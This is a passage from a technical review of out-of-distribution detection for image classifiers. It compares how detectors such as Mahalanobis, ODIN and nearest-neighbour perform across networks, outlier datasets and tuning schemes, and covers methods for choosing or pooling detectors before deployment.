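| ODIN beats softmax | 14 | 13 |

With the full data, Mahalanobis looks like the best choice, although it still loses to ODIN on a quarter of the pairs. With less data, ODIN does better than Mahalanobis. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this reversal to the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score, which takes many samples to estimate. When they tuned both detectors on outliers, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 11 pairs with the full data and 6 with a tenth of it, so tuning reduced the reversal but did not eliminate it.

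They built two toy datasets to explain why neither type of score is always better. Each has two classes of points in the plane that a linear classifier separates perfectly. In the first, the outliers lie far from all the ID points and far from the line between the classes. A linear classifier grows more confident with distance from that line, so it is more confident about every outlier than about any ID point, and the softmax score has an AUROC of 0%. Scoring points by their distance to the nearest training point gives an AUROC of 100%.

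In the second dataset, the outliers lie close to the line, where the classifier is least confident, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 100%. The distance score's AUROC falls to 32.5% because a few stray ID points also lie near the line. Each outlier is therefore close to some training point, while many ordinary ID points are more spread out. Both scores come from models that classify every ID test point correctly, so neither failure can be predicted from classification accuracy.

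Some detectors vary much more than others across outlier sets. *RankOOD* (2025) reports results with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, where an ensemble version of the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 98.2% on handwritten digits but 42.3% on Places365 scenes, which is worse than chance. The softmax baseline stayed between 76% and 82% on all six outlier sets. A builder who tested only on digits would choose the ensemble, but the baseline did better on each of the other five sets.

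### The same rule on different networks

Performance depends as much on the network as on the scoring rule. Xue and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour rule to seven networks trained on CIFAR-10, six with the ordinary classification loss and one, a second ResNet-18, with a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss places related images close together in feature space and unrelated ones far apart. The table gives the FPR in per cent at a TPR of 95%.

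| Network | SVHN | iSUN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 28.0 | 24.7 | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| ResNet-18, contrastive | 2.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 38.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 26.5 | 29.5 | 36.6 | 46.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 41.4 | 47.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 25.7 | 19.8 | 40.6 | 47.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.0 | 22.3 | 38.6 | 47.7 |
| DenseNet | 10.2 | 10.9 | 50.1 | 49.4 |

With the scoring rule fixed, the false positive rate on house numbers ranges from 2.4% to 35.0% across the seven networks. Changing only the loss of the ResNet-18 removed most of its errors on house numbers but few of its errors on iSUN. The DenseNet is the best of the seven on iSUN but the worst on Places365. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to the training data, all seven networks accept more than a third of the outliers.

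Larger networks trained or fine-tuned for ImageNet show an even clearer reversal. Xue and colleagues compared six of them, and the two that did worst on iNaturalist's wildlife photographs did best on textures. A contrastive ResNet-50 accepted 30.5% of the wildlife and 15.5% of the textures. DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned its features without labels, accepted 3.8% of the wildlife and 35.7% of the textures. Xue and colleagues chose the number of neighbours for DINOv2 to minimise its FPR, so a poor choice of that number is unlikely to explain its high FPR on textures.

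In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) separated the influence of training from that of architecture. They ran 21 detectors from the OpenOOD benchmark on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. They used eight outlier sets in four categories: near, far, extreme (such as handwritten digits) and synthetic. They then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its possible causes.

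The category of outlier accounted for 34% of the variation in performance. The pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector did alone. A detector that does well on one network may therefore do badly on another, even when both networks have the same architecture and training images. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near outliers, which are hard for every detector, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

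More accurate classifiers aren't always better at detecting outliers. Among networks less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 (76.2%), detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. Shafaei and colleagues had earlier found that several detectors worked better on VGG networks than on more accurate ResNets.

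Krumpl and colleagues also found that several detectors did best or nearly best on the standard network. One of them, SCALE, rescales the network's activations before computing an energy score. It had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, but its results varied widely between training recipes. GRAM, which uses correlations between features at several layers, ranked second and lost less than two points of AUROC on average when the recipe changed. Developers probably designed detectors such as SCALE around the standard network, so a benchmark that uses only that network overstates how well they perform.

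### Searching for failures

An outlier dataset is a finite sample, so a detector can score almost perfectly on it and still fail on similar images that it doesn't include. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) searched for such images in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*. They trained a generative network on SVHN to produce new house numbers, then searched for inputs to the network that produced the images a given detector scored as most normal. The search is a random walk that spends more time where the detector scores the images as more normal. They ran a second search over changes to the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of real house numbers, and a third over generated faces.

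The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of three detectors with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. CSI combines several scores from a network that learned its features without labels.

| Detector | Real house numbers | Altered colours | Generated house numbers | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 48.4 | 16.9 | 4.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 95.3 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 99.2 | 89.3 | 48.4 |

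The three detectors perform almost equally on real house numbers, but their results on generated ones differ by more than 70 points. The Mahalanobis detector usually rates the generated images as more normal than real CIFAR-10 pictures, even though Yoon and colleagues had tuned it on held-out images from the same outlier dataset. CSI holds up best on house numbers but falls below chance on faces, where outlier exposure does better.

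A search for the worst images gives little indication of how often a detector will meet them, so these figures don't estimate its ordinary performance. They do show that detectors that tie on a standard test can perform very differently on other images.

Detectors can also fail on simple images that take no search to find. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduces 17 sets of simple synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones, as "unit tests" for ImageNet detectors. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images as in-distribution. On a pretrained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image, while the softmax baseline rejected them all.

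This was a common problem for detectors that use the network's features. The Mahalanobis detector, its variant relative Mahalanobis, and ViM, which combines features with logits, were among the strongest on natural photographs, but each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. A covered lens or a broken camera can produce a black image, so these failures could easily occur in use. However, the Mahalanobis detector rejected all the black, white and grey images on a pretrained vision transformer, so the failures depend on the network as well as the detector.

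Bitterwolf and colleagues also collected NINCO, a set of 5,879 natural photographs in 64 categories, and measured the FPR for each category separately. This revealed failures that an average over the whole dataset would hide. Their best detector, the Mahalanobis rule on the same transformer, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which the network confuses with bagels.

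### Mislabelled test images

Some apparent failures occur because the outlier test sets contain ID objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each outlier set commonly used with ImageNet and counted those that showed an ImageNet category. The share was 59.5% in Places, 57.0% in Species and 25.6% in Textures, but only 2.5% in the plant images from iNaturalist. Some categories overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other images have an ID object in the background.

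A detector that correctly accepts such an image gets a false positive for it. If c is the share of ID images in the outlier set and a is the share of those that the detector accepts, then

measured FPR = c · a + (1 − c) · true FPR

With c = 0.57, as in Species, and a = 0.95, a detector that caught every real outlier would still have a measured FPR of 54%.

The error can also favour the weaker network. One photograph in Bitterwolf and colleagues' study shows a flying fox, a real outlier, in front of oranges, an ImageNet category. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with confidence, and the test counted this as a mistake. A ResNet-50 took the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the detector rejected the image, which counted as correct. Removing ID images from Species lowered the Mahalanobis detector's FPR by 33.2 points and the softmax baseline's by 25.6,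 so the contamination had hidden part of the Mahalanobis detector's advantage.

Cleaning reduces the variation between outlier sets but doesn't remove it. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA02-L, a recent pretrained vision transformer, on eleven common sets and on Bitterwolf and colleagues' cleaned samples of them. It reported the lowest FPR among 21 detectors for each set. With cleaning, the average of these fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, and their standard deviation across sets fell from about 14 points to about 10. The cleaned results still ranged from 0.5% on plants to 35.7% on a set of other ImageNet categories, and six detectors each had the lowest FPR on at least one cleaned set.

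Some images are not clearly outliers or non-outliers, though. For example, an "African bush elephant" is officially an outlier for a classifier with the category "African elephant". *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats being an outlier as a matter of degree. The paper sorts images into eight levels by how far their content is from ImageNet's, using features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

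For most detectors on a ResNet-50, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest level to the highest. Two detectors, GradNorm and RankFeat, barely improved, and Long and colleagues suspect that they respond to low-level image features instead. Distance from the ID data therefore explains much of the variation for most detectors, but not for these two.

### Chance and experimental detail

Small test sets add some noise. If the true FPR is p, an estimate from n outliers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most two percentage points for 655 images. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked this by drawing 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of their larger outlier sets. Sampling typically moved the FPR by less than two points, which is too little to explain the spread of 13 to 16 points between datasets, depending on the network.

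Retraining the network and changing which categories count as normal also add noise. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) simulated 1,000 experiments per method, then repeatedly drew five trials for each and picked the method with the best average as the winner. Five trials were too few to give a stable winner. On Tiny ImageNet, with one common measure, every method, including the simple baseline, had more than a 15% chance of winning.

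Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution detection experiments are not reliable*, found that small experimental details can change the ranking of detectors. In one comparison, they used three variants of the same ResNet architectures and got unstable results on several detection measures. Such details rarely appear in a summary table. Zhang and colleagues add that papers use very different outlier sets, which makes their results hard to compare.

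These sources of error matter most for small differences. Xue and colleagues give one result per network, so the gap between 25.7% and 26.5% on house numbers for two of their ResNets could be due to chance. The gap between 2.4% and 35.0% is much less likely to be.

### Whether newer networks narrow the spread

Newer pretrained networks detect outliers much better on average, but the gap between easy and hard outlier sets is as wide as before. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight networks on 14 existing sets and Fi-ImageNet-1k, a new set of 655 images. The table gives the FPR in per cent for four of the networks, using the best of the 21 detectors for each set. These figures are optimistic because a builder couldn't choose the best detector without knowing the outliers.

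| Network | Average of 14 sets | Easiest set | Hardest set | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.1 | 31.4 | 73.1 | 80.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 23.5 | 0.8 | 51.6 | 67.8 |
| EVA02-L | 21.2 | 1.2 | 48.2 | 65.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 27.8 | 1.4 | 53.0 | 64.4 |

The average share of outliers accepted falls by more than half from the ResNet-50 to EVA02-L, but the gap between the easiest and hardest sets grows from 42 to 47 points. The networks' ranking also depends on the outlier set. DINOv3-7B, the largest of the eight, accepts fewer Places images than EVA02-L (17.8% versus 25.3%) but more images from one of the harder sets (51.4% versus 33.1%).

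Fi-ImageNet-1k is hard by design. Its images come from ImageNet's own validation set, where people had mistakenly labeled them as ID categories before annotators found that they showed something else. More than half show a close relative of the category they were labeled with. Results on this dataset are therefore better evidence about near outliers than about outliers in general.

Performance also depends on the type of pretraining. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more categories, usually helped, while networks pretrained with CLIP classified images very accurately but detected outliers surprisingly badly. The gains from ImageNet-21k were much the same for outlier categories that it doesn't contain, which suggests that they don't come only from seeing the outlier categories during pretraining.

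Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which can compare an image with any written label. Their detector measures how an image's similarity is divided between the names of ID categories and a list of other names. When the list came from a dictionary-like database, the average FPR over eight models was 1.2% on iNaturalist plants and 74.6% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. When a language model wrote a list of close relatives of each ID category, the average was 40.4% on iNaturalist and 58.6% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The choice of names therefore affects performance in much the same way as the choice of auxiliary outliers.

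Supplying the true names of the outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k lowered the FPR to 13.8%. No deployed detector could have that list, but the result suggests that the models' features already contain most of the information needed, and that the missing part is which outliers to expect.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2026) also varies the normal data, testing seven detectors on 17 ID datasets with three vision-language models. Every detector had an FPR above 80% on at least one ID dataset. Among the five detectors that use no outside list of names, changing only the model changed which one performed best in 7 of 13 comparisons.

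They trace many of the reversals to two quantities. Let ℓ_c be the similarity between an image and the name of category c. Then

level = max ℓ_c  
sharpness = max ℓ_c − mean ℓ_c

A softmax score discards the level, as in the house-number example, and here it keeps only the sharpness. On a dataset of bird species, where the level separates ID images from outliers, the softmax score had an FPR of 23%, compared with 2% for the largest similarity. On ImageNet, the sharpness is more useful and the softmax score does better.

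A builder knows the ID data and the model before deployment, and so can at least study this part of the variation in advance. However, these tests used only images, so the results may not apply to detectors that screen the text given to a language model.

Results are worse on data other than the usual photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) cites medical and industrial benchmarks in which the performance of many detectors varies substantially outside the settings they were developed in. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, detectors perform close to chance. Across 264 settings, every detector that used no labelled outliers had a median AUROC within one point of chance. The best of them averaged 53.1%, and even probes trained with labels averaged about 54%.

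## Choosing a detector before any deployment data arrive

Mondal and colleagues found, on both a DenseNet and a ResNet-18, that changing the outliers used for tuning can change the ranking of detectors. Some builders have no outliers to tune on. They can simulate outliers from the training data and tune the detector on those, or use results on earlier benchmarks to predict which detector will do best.

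### Holding out training classes

Mondal and colleagues simulate outliers by removing classes from the training data. A network that trained on CIFAR-10 without the horses has no horse class, so photographs of horses are outliers for it. The full procedure has six steps, where n is the number of classes and φ stands for the detector's settings:

1. Pick M classes at random and train a new network on the other n − M.
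2. Draw a tuning sample with equal numbers of images from the kept classes and the held-out ones. Repeat this S times.
3. Repeat the first two steps for N random choices of classes.
4. Search for the settings φ with the highest average AUROC over all the networks and samples.
5. Do all this for several values of M, draw fresh samples, and keep the value of M with the highest AUROC on them.
6. Apply the winning settings to the original network, which trained on all n classes.

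The quantity in step 4 is

A(φ | M) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/S) Σⱼ AUROC(φ; network i, sample j)

Without the averaging, the search could choose settings that are good at catching a single held-out class, such as trucks, but miss other outliers. Mondal and colleagues search with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try.

If M is small, the simulated outliers have little variety, but if it is large, the retrained networks differ too much from the one the builder will deploy.

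The rule in step 5 doesn't really settle this trade-off. Each value of M uses different networks and outliers, so a higher AUROC may only mean that the held-out classes were easier to detect. On ImageNet-200, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the researchers tried holding out 10, 20, 30 and 40 classes. For three of the five detectors, their main results match the runs with 10 held-out classes, which had the lowest or joint-lowest average test AUROC of the four options. The poor choice made little difference, since the best option was less than one point better in each case.

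### Comparison with noise and adversarial images

Simpler ways to make outliers without collecting any include generating images of pure Gaussian noise and turning ID images into adversarial ones. Both have a strength setting, which Mondal and colleagues chose with the same fresh-sample rule they used for M.

They compared the three kinds of simulated outlier on detectors with different numbers of settings. The nearest-neighbour detector has one, the number of neighbours k. VRA has three. It changes each activation z in the network's features before computing an energy score:

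- if z is below α, it becomes 0
- if z is between α and β, it becomes z + γ
- if z is above β, it becomes β

PLF generalises this to a function made of three straight segments, with seven settings. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over six outlier sets for CIFAR (using a ResNet-18) and five for ImageNet (using a ResNet-50).

| ID data | Detector | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on held-out classes |
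|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbour | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | VRA | 74.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | PLF | 86.0 | 87.6 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Nearest neighbour | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | VRA | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | PLF | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet | Nearest neighbour | 71.4 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet | VRA | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet | PLF | 84.5 | 84.2 | 86.4 |

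Held-out classes give the best average for VRA and PLF on all three ID datasets, but they beat adversarial images by only one or two points. Most of the large gaps are between noise and the other two methods.

Mondal and colleagues suggest that detectors with many settings overfit to noise or adversarial images. The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation. When PLF was tuned on noise, its AUROC on handwritten digits was 51.8%, barely above chance, compared with 78.7% when it was tuned on held-out classes. Tuning on noise also gave less stable results, with standard deviations of up to 11.7 points, compared with at most 1.7 for held-out classes.

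But a detector with a single setting can still be tuned badly. On ImageNet, noise tuning lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's performance by 11 points on average. On iNaturalist's wildlife photographs, its AUROC was 63.8% when tuned with noise and 86.0% when tuned with held-out classes, and only its one setting, k, differed. On a smaller network, MobileNet-V2, the same detector's results with the three tuning methods were within half a point of each other.

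Held-out classes were also a poor choice for tuning ASH, a detector that keeps only the largest activations and has one setting, the number to keep. In 15 comparisons across three ImageNet networks, tuning on held-out classes never gave the best result. Tuning on noise was best on all five outlier sets with MobileNet-V2, and tuning on adversarial images was best on most sets with the other two networks.

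For PLF on ImageNet with the ResNet-50, held-out classes were best on three of the five outlier sets, although the paper's text says all five. Noise was better on textures, with an AUROC of 95.4% against 90.3%, and very slightly better on OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. Held-out classes had their largest advantage on SSB-hard, a set of near outliers, with 73.8% against 64.5%.

### When real tuning outliers still win

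A builder who has some outliers can tune on them instead of on held-out classes. Mondal and colleagues compared the two approaches, using OpenOOD's standard tuning sets as the outliers (Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR and OpenImage-O for ImageNet). They ran five detectors on four ID datasets, which gives 20 comparisons on near outliers and 20 on far ones. Tuning on held-out classes did better in 12 of the near comparisons but only 4 of the far ones, and it did worse in all ten far comparisons on the two ImageNet datasets.

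The pattern is clearest for PLF, shown here as AUROC in per cent.

| ID data | Near, given outliers | Near, held-out classes | Far, given outliers | Far, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.7 | 86.8 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 80.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.2 | 82.7 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
| ImageNet | 76.8 | 78.1 | 95.3 | 91.9 |

A held-out class comes from the same collection as the in-distribution data and differs only in its subject, so it is a near outlier by OpenOOD's original definition. Mondal and colleagues conjectured that a detector tuned on these hard cases would also handle easier, far outliers. On ImageNet, the tuned detector gained about a point on near outliers but lost more than three on far ones.

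The comparison somewhat favours the given outliers because, for both ImageNet and CIFAR, they come from the same source as part of the test data. A builder whose tuning outliers were less well matched might get worse results than these.

The method therefore assumes that real outliers will resemble missing classes. That seems reasonable for a wildlife classifier that will be shown new species, but much less so for one whose outliers will mostly be scanned documents and images from broken cameras. The method also assumes that settings that suit the retrained networks will suit the original one.

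The main drawback is the amount of retraining. For CIFAR-10, the researchers tried five values of M with ten random choices each, so they trained 50 extra networks. They trained 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 per architecture for ImageNet. They found this manageable on ordinary workstations because all the networks were convolutional classifiers, but they expect the method to need a lot of computation for image segmentation and large language models. Starting from a network pretrained on a huge general collection may create a further problem, since the network could have learned about the held-out classes before the builder removed them.

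A builder who has found good settings for each detector still has to choose among them. After tuning on held-out classes, the nearest-neighbour detector beat ASH by 12 points on CIFAR-10 but lost to it by 6 on ImageNet. The builder could rank the tuned detectors by AUROC on the held-out classes, but Mondal and colleagues don't report whether that ranking would match the one on real outliers.

### Predicting the winner from past benchmarks

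Benchmarks such as OpenOOD have produced thousands of results for known detectors on known datasets. In *MetaOOD*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use such results to predict which detector will do best on a new problem. They assume that a detector that did well on similar data is likely to do well again.

They start from a performance matrix in which each row is a pair of datasets (one ID, one of outliers), each column is a detector, and each entry is that detector's AUROC on that pair. Their matrix has 11 detectors and four ID datasets, and this excerpt (in per cent) illustrates how much the entries vary. OpenMax scores an input by how extreme the distance is between its logits and the centre of its class. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing.

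| ID data | Outliers | OpenMax | Mahalanobis | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | iNaturalist | 90.1 | 86.5 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 92.9 | 96.8 | 72.6 |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 97.6 | 72.9 | 99.8 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | 93.7 | 61.2 | 74.3 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 89.7 | 89.8 | 72.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | iNaturalist | 94.1 | 99.6 | 47.2 |

To predict an entry for a new pair, the method needs to measure how similar the new datasets are to old ones. Qin and colleagues write a short description of each dataset, covering what the images show and how large they are. They take descriptions of the detectors from a software library's documentation. A language model then converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

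The last step is an ordinary regression. Let a, b and c be the embeddings of the ID dataset, the outlier dataset and the detector. A model f built from many small decision trees learns to predict the known entries of the matrix:

f(a, b, c) ≈ AUROC

For a new pair of datasets, the method computes f for all 11 detectors and picks the one with the highest prediction. This takes seconds because the method only has to process a few sentences of text. Filling in the matrix takes far longer but only has to happen once.

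*M3OOD* applies the same idea to video. It chooses among nine detectors using results on five collections of clips of human actions, such as cooking or swimming. Its embeddings come from the clips instead of from descriptions. They combine the output of a pretrained video network, which processes the images and the motion between frames, with simple statistics such as colourfulness and the number of edges.

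### How well the predictions work

Both studies compared their method with simpler ways of choosing a detector. For each test pair, they ranked the selection methods by the AUROC of the detector each one picked, then averaged the ranks (lower is better). The image comparison covered 24 test pairs and 12 selection methods, and the video comparison covered 12 test pairs and 11 methods.

| How to choose | Average rank, images | Average rank, video |
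|---|---|---|
| The study's own predictor | 3.17 | 2.71 |
| Same predictor, with image statistics instead of text | 4.38 | – |
| Factorise the matrix (ALORS) | 4.48 | 4.38 |
| Best average on past pairs | 4.48 | 4.50 |
| Ask GPT-4o mini | 4.48 | 6.00 |
| Best on the most similar past pair | 6.38 | 4.00 |
| Neural version of factorising (NCF) | 7.02 | 6.58 |
| Best on the most similar cluster of past pairs | 7.13 | 5.25 |
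| Random choice | 7.92 | 6.75 |
| Average the scores of all detectors | 8.71 | 8.75 |
| Always the softmax baseline | 9.04 | 8.92 |
| Always Mahalanobis | – | 8.17 |
| Always ODIN | 10.83 | – |

The predictors ranked first in both studies, and random choice did clearly worse than using past results. Past benchmarks therefore provide useful information about new pairs, at least when the new pairs are similar to those in the studies.

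A single good default is a harder baseline to beat. GPT-4o mini, a language model that saw only the descriptions, recommended OpenMax for every pair of image datasets. Two other baselines have the same average rank as GPT-4o mini and the same p-value in the significance tests, which suggests that they also always chose OpenMax. Qin and colleagues' predictor beat all three, with a p-value of 0.018 for each comparison. But they ran 11 such tests, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for that many. The 24 pairs also share datasets, so they aren't independent trials.

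An average rank doesn't show how large the differences are, because losing by a tenth of a point counts as much as losing by ten points. The performance matrix allows a rough check. With CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as the ID data and five large outlier sets for each, OpenMax is the best of the 11 detectors or within one point of the best in 12 of the 15 pairs. In the other three, the outliers are textures and the best detector leads OpenMax by 2.6 to 4.0 points. With Fashion-MNIST as the ID data, the Mahalanobis detector beats OpenMax by 5 to 9 points on each of the five outlier sets. A selection method that uses OpenMax by default therefore needs to find the best detector only for textures and Fashion-MNIST to do nearly as well as possible on these 20 pairs.

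One of those exceptions may have leaked into the training data. Qin and colleagues say that their split keeps every test dataset out of training, but the training and test outliers both include the same collection of textures, listed in the matrix once as "Texture" and once as "Textures". With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of 96.78% on one and 96.83% on the other. The predictor could have learned from the training copy to choose a different detector for textures, and then done so on the test copy.

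The video study has a similar overlap. Eight of its 12 test pairs involve far outliers, and in six of these eight the outlier collection also appears in training as outliers for a different ID dataset. The sample is also small, and *M3OOD* reports no significant difference between its predictor and either matrix factorisation (p = 0.13) or using the detector that did best on the most similar past pair (p = 0.06).

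Using one detector throughout would again have worked well. ViM was the best detector or within one point of it on 8 of the 12 video pairs, and averaged 1.4 points below the best. But nobody could have been sure of this in advance, and choosing the detector with the best past average did not reliably select ViM or perform as well as the predictor.

### Whether the method really needs no labels

Qin and colleagues call their method unsupervised because nobody has to label which test images are outliers. The past results in the matrix do require labels, but these already exist, and the only input for the new problem is text.

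However, part of that text describes the outliers. If a classifier will encounter house numbers, for example, the method's input includes a sentence describing the outliers as digits from street-view photographs. The predictor relies heavily on this information. Its decision trees used features of the outlier description about as often as those of the ID description, averaging 0.52 and 0.53 splits per feature, respectively.

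A builder usually can't write that sentence before deployment. One who can could also collect a few hundred similar images and measure the candidates' false positive rates directly. The prediction would then save time but provide no new information.

A vague description might be enough, which would make the requirement less serious. Qin and colleagues reworded all their descriptions and found little change in the results. Their reworded text for Tiny ImageNet describes the wrong dataset, the 80 million web photographs from the outlier exposure experiments. But both versions still indicate roughly what the outliers look like. Qin and colleagues did not test a missing description or one of a quite different kind of outlier.

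Without a description, a builder could list several types of outlier that might turn up and average the predictions over them. This works neatly for AUROC, because the AUROC on a mixture of outliers equals the weighted average of the AUROCs on its parts. If wₒ is the expected share of type o among the outliers, the builder picks the detector with the highest value of

Σₒ wₒ · (predicted AUROC on type o)

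In some cases, knowing the ID data is enough to choose a detector. With Fashion-MNIST as the ID data, the Mahalanobis detector is best on 11 of the 12 outlier sets in the matrix, so almost any weights would select it.

With ImageNet as the ID data, the weights given to the outlier types can affect which detector is best. ODIN is the best of the 11 detectors on house numbers but trails OpenMax by 19 points on iNaturalist. If those were the only two types, ODIN would be the better choice only if house numbers made up more than about 90% of the outliers. Since OpenMax trails ODIN by just two points on house numbers, a cautious builder would choose OpenMax without knowing the weights. But this reasoning holds only if the real outliers resemble a type on the list, which no past benchmark can guarantee.

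*M3OOD* needs more than a description because it computes its embeddings from the test clips, with ID clips and outliers mixed together. The clips don't need labels, but a builder can't use the method in this form until deployment data arrive. It is closer to methods that rank detectors on an unlabelled batch.

Both studies acknowledge that their methods depend on past datasets similar to the new one. At present, the predictor always names a detector, even when nothing in its records is close to the new problem. Both studies propose that future versions be able to return "I do not know" in such cases.

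### A test on unfamiliar domains

A fairer test of this approach would keep whole domains out of training. Sylligardos, Paparrizos and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *MSAD* for anomaly detection in time series, such as heart recordings and sensor readings. They trained classifiers to predict which of 12 anomaly detectors would be most accurate on a given series, and tested 234 versions of these selectors on more than 1,980 series.

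When the new series came from domains that also appeared in training, the best selectors were up to 2.3 times as accurate as the best single detector and 1.9 times as accurate as averaging the scores of all 12 detectors.

The advantage disappeared on unfamiliar domains, such as when a selector trained on heart recordings was tested on measurements from robots. Selectors that chose one detector did no better there than averaging the scores of all 12. Sylligardos and colleagues got better results by letting the selector choose several detectors and combining their scores. This matched or sometimes beat the average of all 12 while running fewer detectors.

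Time series differ from images, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, these selectors were given the actual series, anomalies included, and a builder has no such data before deployment. If a selector with that much information can't pick a single winner in a new domain, one working from a written description probably can't either. This suggests that the good results on images and video depend on how similar the test pairs were to the training pairs.

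Averaging was a strong baseline for time series but did worse than random choice in both OOD studies. Qin and colleagues attribute the poor OOD results to consistently weak detectors that pull the average down. The different scales of the raw scores could also matter.

### Judging detectors without labels or past results

A builder with no relevant past results might hope to judge each detector by its output alone, for instance by preferring one whose scores fall into two well-separated groups or one that agrees with most of the other candidates.

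In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested seven strategies for choosing an outlier detection model without labels. On each of 39 tasks, every strategy chose among 297 models (eight detectors with many different settings) using only the unlabelled data and the models' scores. They concluded that none of the seven strategies would be useful in practice. The selected models were only about as good as a state-of-the-art detector with randomly chosen settings.

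That result is discouraging for choosing a detector before deployment, because the task Ma and colleagues set was easier in one respect. They gave each strategy data that already contained the outliers, mixed in with normal inputs, whereas a builder at this stage can run the candidate detectors only on ID data.

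## Pooling many detectors for each input

A builder who can't predict which detector will suit the outliers can run several and combine their results. Xue and colleagues do this with ZODE, short for Zoo-based OOD Detection Enhancement. ZODE applies one scoring rule to a model library, a set of differently trained networks, so each network serves as a separate detector. It accepts an input as ID only if no detector in the library flags it as unusual.

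Pooling can help only if the networks miss different outliers, and sometimes they do. For each of five ImageNet networks, Xue and colleagues found a photograph of a texture that it detected and the other four missed, so each network alone missed four of the five photographs.

### Why one alarm is not enough

Suppose the builder sets seven detectors to a TPR of 95% each and flags an input as soon as one detector rejects it. An ID input then has to pass all seven. If the detectors make their errors independently, the chance of this is

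0.95⁷ = 0.698

so the pooled detector rejects 30% of normal inputs instead of 5%. With m detectors that each reject a share α of ID inputs, the pooled rate is 1 − (1 − α)^m, which approaches 100% as the library grows. It is already 51% for 14 detectors.

Stricter thresholds solve this problem. The Bonferroni rule flags an input only if at least one detector gives it a p-value of at most α/m, which is 0.0071 for seven detectors and α = 0.05. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the rule flags at most 5% of ID inputs, however the detectors are related. But *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the ZODE paper, objects that very strict detectors catch only extreme outliers. For example, an input with a p-value of 0.01 under all seven detectors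 would pass.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg rule

ZODE relaxes the threshold when several detectors agree. It uses a procedure that the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995 for studies that test many hypotheses at once:

1. Run the input through all m networks and compute its p-value under each one.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the j-th smallest p-value with jα/m.
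4. Let k be the largest j whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If there is no such j, accept the input as ID. Otherwise flag it, and list the k networks with the smallest p-values as the ones that detected it.

Here is an example with seven detectors and α = 0.05.

| Rank j | p-value | Threshold 0.05j/7 | At or below? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.0071 | No |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0143 | No |
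| 3 | 0.03 | 0.0214 | No |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.0286 | No |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.0357 | No |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.0429 | No |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.0500 | No |

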